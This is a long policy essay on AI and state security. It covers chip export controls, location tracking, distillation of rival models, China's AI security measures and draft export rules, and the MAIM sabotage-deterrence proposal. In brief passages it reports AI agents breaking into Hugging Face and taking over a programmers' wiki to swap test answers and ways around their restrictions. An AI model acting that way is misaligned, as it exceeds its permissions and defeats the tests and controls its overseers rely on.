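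The United States also controls most of the world's supply of high-end AI computing power. A Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) put the American share at about 74 percent in October 2025, against 14 percent for China.

Records of chips can show how many a company has, where they are and who rents them. An analyst can use the number of chips to estimate the largest training run the company could finish in a given time. But the records do not show what the chips are used for. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that a chip in a Singapore server might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. The records also do not show how a model behaves. OpenAI's servers would have looked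 equally busy whether its agents were solving the hacking test or breaking into Hugging Face.

Someone running stolen weights can escape notice too, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Egan reports that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so a project that needs a huge data centre today may fit into a much smaller one in a few years.

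### From training reports to customer checks

Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, their safety tests, who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that critics said Congress had meant for securing supplies, not for collecting information about software. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The NSA's scheme of June 2026 gives the government some of the same information, but only if developers volunteer it.

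In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report any foreigner who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

Customer checks have since returned as conditions on chip sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began considering them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In return, exporters must give the government a list of any intended cloud customers in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. This requirement may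 now apply to few sales, because Nvidia says it has stopped selling H200s under those licences.

### The rule of November 2026

Export controls long failed to stop Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips from renting them in other countries. Just Security reports that Chinese laboratories have carried their training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*,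 2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 of them would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that Biden's order covered. The limit therefore looks very low for a rule meant to catch frontier projects. But at the rate of improvement Egan describes, reaching the same ability four years later would take a sixty-fourth of the computation, which 750 chips could finish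 in about two months. A low limit makes more sense if the aim is to stop a company from later catching up with today's models.

The US government has few inspectors abroad, so it relies on suppliers to question their customers. An exporter must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its clients. If the data centre will not share this information, the government presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers an intermediary that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

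Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because the government thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from there. Chips for American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the buyer, destination, product and quantity each month.

The Commerce Department may not have full legal authority for its new rule on remote access to AI chips, because its own earlier opinions put cloud computing outside export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. The rule has a firmer legal basis in one respect than the June ban on Anthropic's models, because it attaches a condition to chips that the government already controls, whereas the June letter treated access to a model as an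 export. That basis is weaker when a foreign data centre changes customers and no chip moves.

The department also published the limit, so companies can see what it forbids, and will accept comments until 19 January. But the rule took effect immediately, so they could not object beforehand.

### Trackers in the boxes

In August 2025 Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge of the practice, reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to end up in China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report and names Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among the manufacturers.

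If the sources were right, placing the trackers was ordinary detective work. Agents chose particular shipments they found suspicious, and a tracker in a box collects no information about the people who later use the chips. The practice still harms diplomatic relations, because an honest foreign buyer can't know whether its own delivery contained a tracker.

AI chip smuggling is a problem, but nobody knows how large. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Court cases and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers use statistical models to guess at the rest. Nvidia puts the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent and calls smuggling "a nonfactor". Its figure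 is hard to compare with the estimate because it counts only what prosecutors have found.

### Trackers in the chips

A bill called the Chip Security Act would go much further than putting trackers in a few shipments. It would require a way to detect whether anyone has diverted exported advanced chips to a country such as China. The Commerce Department would choose among inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

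Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to come at short notice, so an owner with something to hide could move chips in or out before inspectors arrived.

The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the company did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

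Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On 30 November it said that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks where Nvidia's chips are. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes how members of both parties pressed for the Chip Security Act and two related bills.

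On 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to put the three bills into the annual defence bill, and his was the last approval needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but it had not by 5 December. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would also limit Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

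### How signal delay shows where a chip is

Satellite positioning is a poor way to find a smuggled chip, because data centres block the signal and smugglers can fake it. The more promising method is to time a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

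No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The greatest possible distance is the signal's speed multiplied by the reply time, divided by two because the message goes there and back. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds:

200 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

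Hainan, an island off China's southern coast, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even if a smuggler used a radio link at the speed of light, a 10-millisecond reply would mean the chip was within 1,500 km of Singapore. If the chip spent some of that time signing the reply, it would have to be even closer.

A slow reply is much less informative. If it took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in southern China, or in Malaysia on a busy network. An owner can add delay but can't remove it, so the method can prove that a chip is where it should be but can only raise suspicion that it is elsewhere. A chip that has gone offline raises the same suspicion, and officials would have to follow up with a visit.

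Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and inventory software. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The researchers also modelled costs in more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. This strongly favours timed signals if the model's assumptions are sound, but a model cannot show how smugglers will adapt.

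Several servers can narrow down a chip's position. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), citing CSET's estimates, says a worldwide system would need 39 to 500 servers. It adds that smugglers could put chips where the location estimate is ambiguous, such as near a border. Timed signals also cannot reveal that a Chinese company is renting a chip that is legally in Malaysia, so the government also wanted the November rule.

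### A new weakness, or an off switch

The chip's secret key would sit in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which keeps data safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. R Street argues that adding a network connection to this area would defeat its purpose. An attacker could also flood the timing servers with traffic, or interfere with the network so that legitimate chips appeared to have moved.

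Chip monitoring has already leaked information on a small scale. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 AI chips, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. Anyone could read each chip's exact model and identity number. Lava also found a flaw that let outsiders crash the software, and Nvidia has since fixed it. Thirty-two of the chips were advanced Nvidia B300s at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that Lava cautioned that the addresses do not prove where the chips are, since traffic can pass through another country. The discovery gave officials a lead on possible smuggling, but criminals could have used the same information to choose targets.

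Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that some location methods can also restrict where a chip works. A government might want this because it could make smuggled chips useless. But a hospital abroad would be taking a serious risk by relying on computers that the US government could turn off, and a hacker who found the shutoff mechanism could disable chips everywhere. Chinese officials already suspect that American chips contain hidden controls of this kind.

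Supporters of tracking reply that it doesn't require an off switch. The House committee's text mainly requires verifying whether someone has diverted a chip, and a timed signal can do that using only the chip's identity and the reply time. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says this protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. That is a fair description of the timed signal alone, but Nvidia's tool collects more. It installs a program on the customer's servers that sends technical readings to a service Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program can only read data, so it can't act as an off switch, but customers have to trust Nvidia with the readings.

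CSET prefers to put the signing function in firmware, the basic software built into a device. This would be safer than ordinary software and, unlike a hardware change, would work on chips already in use. R Street calls it the least bad choice. R Street's objection would be much weaker if the function could only answer a timing request and independent testers could confirm this before it became compulsory.

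### Copying a model through its answers

A company without enough chips can save computation through distillation. It sends a "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held more than 13 million of these and concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude evaluate answers to get scores for training its own model. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts.

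Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Companies therefore have to compare accounts. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike and uses automatic classifiers to spot requests that are useful for training. It has also tightened identity checks where fraud is most common. The copiers respond by mixing in unrelated questions. Just Security describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and says new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

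OpenAI reported its findings to the House committee on China, and it wants companies and the government to share more intelligence about these campaigns. American law limits what companies can share voluntarily. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for protecting a company's own rights or property, which might cover accounts opened by fraud. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service, so a company would have to show more than that, such as the use of false identities.

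Just Security argues that the government should treat distillation as a national security matter. It proposes putting the three companies on the Entity List, which would block most American technology exports to them, then sanctioning the people and resellers involved, and finally freezing the companies' assets if they do not stop. It gives two main reasons. The first is that a copied model may keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards, and anyone can download it if the copier publishes the weights. The second is that the Chinese military has bought dozens of systems built on DeepSeek's models.

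The article concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a student model gained from a particular campaign. This gap is serious because the companies reporting the theft also sell competing products, and a lower-cost Chinese rival would hurt their business even if it posed no danger to anyone. Their complaint can also sound hypocritical, because American companies trained their own models on internet material they often had no permission to use. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that the United States has little capacity to refine.

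Fraud on this scale deserves a response, but most of it looks like a matter for contract law, computer-crime law and better account checks. Sanctions would be easier to justify against a company that had copied a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown software flaws, and then released it without safeguards. The government would need to show evidence that the company had done this, not only that the American lead was narrowing.

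### What ordinary customers give up

Tracking a chip's location reveals little about the people who rent it, while checking customers reveals more. The November limit is far above what a small business would rent, but a data centre must still ask all its small clients who owns them to be sure that twenty of them don't all belong to one Chinese company. The data centre may then pass their answers to the chip exporter, which may pass them to the US government, which most of these customers have never dealt with.

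Richard Rudometkin is an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that supplies AI servers in Malaysia. He told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now had to meet further compliance requirements. He supports measures against smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region".

Monitoring for distillation is more intrusive because the useful evidence is in the conversations. A university researcher who puts thousands of test questions to a model can look much like someone trying to copy it, and so can a safety group looking for dangerous answers. If a company bans such a user by mistake, the harm is usually small and a quick appeal can fix it. The harm would be greater if the company had also reported the user to an intelligence agency, because the user might never find out.

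A narrower design could avoid much of this. Data centres could keep the ownership records and report only customers above the limit, while officials audited a sample. AI companies could report networks of false accounts without including the contents of messages, and hand over conversations only under a court order. Egan also recommends technical methods that protect privacy, partly because America's allies are uneasy about depending on American chips. These limits would make some evasion harder to spot, but would give cloud customers in places such as São Paulo or Kuala Lumpur less reason to look for a Chinese supplier.

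## How China treats AI as a matter of state security

China's government also describes AI as a security matter, but it doesn't have to win a free vote or persuade an independent court before it acts. That makes it harder to identify the audience, the people who must accept a threat before a securitising move succeeds. Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the audience is local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public, and that the central government uses security language about AI to mobilise them.

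None of these groups can vote China's leaders out, but the leaders depend on their work. City officials decide which industrial parks to fund, companies decide what to build, and students choose what to study. If they believe the country's safety depends on AI, Beijing doesn't need to order each of them to act. Zeng thinks the argument persuades people partly because of China's historical anxiety about technology. Many Chinese people blame the country's nineteenth-century defeats on backward weapons and industry. The Communist Party's concern for its own survival and the rivalry with the United States also make the argument more persuasive.

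At first, China's government linked AI to national security but promoted the industry more than it restricted it. In July 2017 China's cabinet published a national AI plan that stressed national security and told local governments to "forcefully develop new AI industries". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation. Chinese companies attracted 48 percent of the world's private investment in AI in 2017, though the plan can't explain all of it because it came out midway through the year.

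Zeng also warned that although security language helps to convince people at home, it can make policy more inward-looking and nationalist, which hurts the AI industry it is meant to strengthen.

Since then the central government has taken more control. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, dates the change to 2022, when planners realised that local initiative was not meeting national goals and American export bans had cut off supplies. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping publicly criticised local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries. Bartley thinks the centralised approach is working, but his figures on chips give little support for this. China aimed to make 70 percent of its semiconductors by 2025, but the estimated share in 2024 was 30 percent.

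### Laws, warnings and unpublished notices

Some of China's security measures are public laws. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI that promises state support for research along with stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. AI services for the public must also pass a government security review and register before launch.

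The Ministry of State Security, which runs China's main civilian intelligence service and its secret police, mostly issues warnings about AI. In June 2026 it cautioned developers about relay services, grey-market platforms that give people in China access to foreign models such as Claude. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the ministry warned of privacy breaches and illegal data trading. The advice is sensible because whoever runs a relay can read everything that passes through it.

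In September the minister, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk in an official journal. The first was a threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", which he linked to people using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability that endangered China's infrastructure. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own hacking.

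His fear of Mythos closely matches the American government's. The warning about political security is different because political security means protecting the Party's rule. Any government needs to protect hospitals and power grids from hackers, but a rumour about an official may be true, and a state that treats it as an attack can punish people for spreading it.

Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) summarises an article about AI agents that the ministry published on 17 September. Between May and June, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki for German programmers and posted more than 10,000 messages, using it to swap test answers and ways around their restrictions. The ministry criticised the companies involved for not disclosing this promptly. It advised operators to stop an agent that oversteps its permissions and to keep the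 records. American agencies gave similar advice a month later. Global Times is a Party newspaper, but the facts it reports are broadly consistent with what OpenAI has admitted about its agents.

Restrictions on the use of agents are harder to confirm. In March 2026 government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw, a popular agent that can read a user's files and send messages. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* relied on anonymous sources, who said some notices banned the software on office computers and on phones using the company's network, while others only required approval. One said a ban extended to soldiers' families.

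The government published general safety guidelines for OpenClaw, which told users to give it as few permissions as possible and keep its logs switched on. While some authorities were restricting the tool, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for companies building on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

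Reports of travel limits on AI researchers also depend on unnamed sources. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, the state security authorities can stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security abroad, but the two reports describe official advice and a company's own practice, not bans under that law.

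### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 entries to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements among those 23.

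The bans cover AI that writes malicious code to attack critical systems, agents for sensitive settings such as defence, and models trained on "core data", the government's most sensitive category of data. The licence requirements are much broader. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that helps find software flaws, some chip designs, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and software that recognises voices or translates China's minority languages.

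The core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The first threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order, and it currently covers no released Chinese model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. The second threshold covers four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they often build models that have a huge number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each task. Parameter count therefore identifies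 the leading Chinese models better than computation does, though a developer could avoid the threshold by staying just under 2 trillion. The third test is vague because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings apply.

A company's obligations would also depend on how it supplied the model abroad.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not a technology export |
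| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| On servers that a foreign customer controls | Needs a licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| As a new open release that anyone can download | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Already published | Outside the controls |

The Chinese draft would let foreigners use China's most powerful models online, whereas the American order of June 2026 barred them from using two Anthropic models even online.

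Officials say they want to keep AI under human control, prevent misuse and encourage open-source development. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* summarises a commerce ministry statement in which a spokesperson warned that criminals or other "non-state actors" could get hold of AI that generates malicious code. That is a good reason for the ban on such tools, but a weak one for licensing large models in general, because developers can still publish the weights for anyone, including criminals, to download.

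The wish to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands explains the licensing better. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, but a Chinese security review forced the companies to undo the deal. ChinaTalk points out that under the new rules officials could use export controls to stop a similar sale, even after a company had moved abroad. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a precedent from 2020, when Beijing added algorithms to the export control list while President Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok. Xi has said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so Chinese officials may see no conflict between keeping technology in Chinese hands and protecting national security.

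One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or let a foreigner take control of it. The rule also covers exports they had already begun. Each company must judge for itself whether the rule applies.

The ministry calls the revision routine, and the Global Times commentary *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) says it targets no country. But ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that came with a temporary register. The register doesn't seem to have stopped much so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reprints a state broadcaster's account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed their open releases and foreign licensing within a week. But a government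 would publicise its successes, and two large companies may get faster service than a start-up would.

The comment period closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the bans and licences as a proposal.

### The quarrel over Nvidia's chips

China and the United States have responded to each other's chip policies for years. The exchange that led China to question Nvidia went as follows:

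1. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there.
2. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too. In May members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, with its tracking requirement. In July the administration said it would allow H20 sales after all.
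3. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden ways to control a chip or read its data. It cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one.
4. In August Bloomberg reported that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The same month Reuters reported that American agents had hidden trackers in some chip shipments.
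5. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips.

The Chinese instructions in the last two steps come from press reports, since the government did not publish them.

The argument over tracking looks like a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive step seems threatening to another. American lawmakers wanted to catch smugglers, but a Chinese bank with thousands of American chips couldn't be sure that a tracking function would report only their location, and its regulator had good reason to ask. The news of hidden trackers then made Nvidia's denial less reassuring, although those trackers were in the shipments and servers and weren't part of the chips' design.

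AI chips also make this kind of suspicion likely. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily one state can tell another's military use of a technology from its civilian use. The two uses are very hard to tell apart with AI chips, because the same processor can run product recommendations or help plan an attack.

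The original ban is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, so China did not have to guess the policy's purpose. Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2014, long before the ban. Bartley quotes Xi's pledge to "mobilise all means" to wrest technological supremacy from the United States and other nations.

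Later decisions on both sides also point to deliberate competition. China's reported restrictions spread from the H20 to other chips and to state-funded data centres in general, which helps Chinese chipmakers whether or not the H20 has a backdoor. If Beijing had mainly feared a backdoor, it could have tested the chip and approved it if it found none. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which is hard to explain if it considered the chip dangerous.

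American officials could reply that a lead is defensive because it keeps China's military from getting ahead, and Chinese officials could say the same about self-reliance. But both governments were openly seeking an advantage, and that started the competition. The security dilemma helps explain why it got worse, since neither government could then easily reassure the other.

Chatbots are a better example of the dilemma. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how OpenAI's chatbot made Chinese leaders worry about losing the technological race and about foreign ideas reaching the public. They regulated generative AI and pushed harder to develop their own. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the US government, although both companies had built their chatbots as products.

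### Who can say no

China's draft export controls are more open in one respect than the American measures of 2026. The ministries published numerical limits and gave people a month to comment, while the NSA's threshold for dangerous models is classified and the US government communicated its ban on foreigners using Anthropic's models in a private letter.

Publishing a rule doesn't stop officials from misusing it, so people need someone independent to complain to. The National Intelligence Law requires agencies to respect people's rights and lets citizens report abuses, but the authorities that receive the reports belong to the same system as the agencies. China's courts work under the Party's leadership and can't strike down a law. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, the outcome of a data security review is final.

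Legal limits in the US and Europe are uneven too. The US government withdrew its ban on Anthropic's models before any court could rule on it, no judge approves most American spying abroad, and the EU's AI Act does not cover national security. Still, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain over bulk interception, and when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk, the company sued in two courts, criticised the government in public and won one of the cases. A Chinese AI company that disagreed with the Ministry of State Security could not realistically do the same.

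This difference may spread beyond China. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* argues that China's policy documents and agreements with other countries consistently put the state ahead of individual rights, and that wider use of Chinese AI could strengthen authoritarian government elsewhere. The danger depends a good deal on how people use the models. A foreign company does not come under Chinese surveillance by running a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, although the model may still avoid subjects the Party dislikes.

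### Chinese doubts about the race

Some Chinese experts do not share their government's priorities. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, has joined Western researchers in warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. In September 2026, China's internet regulator also named "loss of control" as a core risk in a new framework for governing AI, which is guidance rather than law.

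Military writers are more enthusiastic. Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI published between 1988 and 2022. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities or companies. They admired American progress and worried about falling further behind. Their interest grew quickly after 2015, when they were studying a new Pentagon strategy, and again after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in this field might never close the gap, "because war may not give you time to catch up."

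Two writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, objected to the rush because they thought that reforming the army on the basis of vague hopes for AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Few of the others agreed, but the selection of articles may exaggerate the enthusiasm, since people who write about military AI usually believe in it. The articles were also all public, so they don't show what commanders say in private.

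Chinese strategists watch the United States closely and already copy American military ideas, so Zeng thinks they might also copy American safety practices if the Americans adopt good ones. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reported in October that the two governments were working on a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

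## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Export controls slow a rival's AI project by keeping chips away from it. A government that feared the project enough might go further and sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between great powers, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation did during the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

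*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It calls its proposed standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards. MAIM relies instead on preventive sabotage, damaging a rival's project before it produces the feared capability.

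### From espionage to missiles

The argument has four steps:

1. A big enough lead in AI could be decisive. A state with the only superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that its rivals could not resist, or find a way to disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger anyway.
2. Rivals can see the lead coming, because frontier projects need enormous data centres and most AI laboratories have weak security against spies.
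3. Rivals can sabotage the project. Large data centres are hard to put underground, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies.
4. A state that raced for a monopoly would therefore expect to lose its project, so it would not race.

The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow very fast.

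*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that sabotage would escalate in stages, giving the rival a chance to stop before any physical attack. A state would start with espionage to find out what its rival was building. It might then use hackers or insiders to spoil a training run quietly, so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers, or the cooling and power systems they need. Physical attacks on data centres would come next, though the paper considers these probably unnecessary. The last stage would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

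Other writers have added to the list. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes assassinating leading researchers, hiring local criminals to cut cables, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above a country to burn out its electronics. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests the much quieter method of using propaganda to inflame local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects that supply them.

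### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call MAIM the default, meaning that states will behave this way whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. But they also want governments to maintain it, and recommend that states tell each other what would provoke an attack, prepare ways to sabotage a project, build data centres far from cities, and eventually allow inspections. Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper did not clearly separate its forecast from its recommendations. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), clarified that they expect states to attack threatening projects by default and propose rules that would make this less chaotic.

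The forecast could be wrong even if each part of it is fairly plausible. Delaney, an AI policy researcher, puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 percent. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack and delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

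These are one researcher's guesses, but they show why it is useful to multiply the probabilities. The whole sequence has only about a one-in-four chance, even though each of the three steps is more likely than not.

Delaney says that whether governments should want MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a slowdown, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that America dominates. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race will probably kill everyone might accept some risk of war to stop it, and has much more reason to than someone who expects researchers to solve the safety problems in time.

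### Would a lead be decisive?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In April 2025, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. China could also steal an American model's weights, and a country that lagged in AI would still have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that six months could become a very large gap if AI systems took over AI research.

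The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that no AI could give a leader high confidence of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force in a first strike. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its control systems off the internet. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and a leader who was 95 percent sure of success would still risk losing several cities.

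That is a strong argument against the first premise, but it doesn't remove the danger of sabotage. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might still attack.

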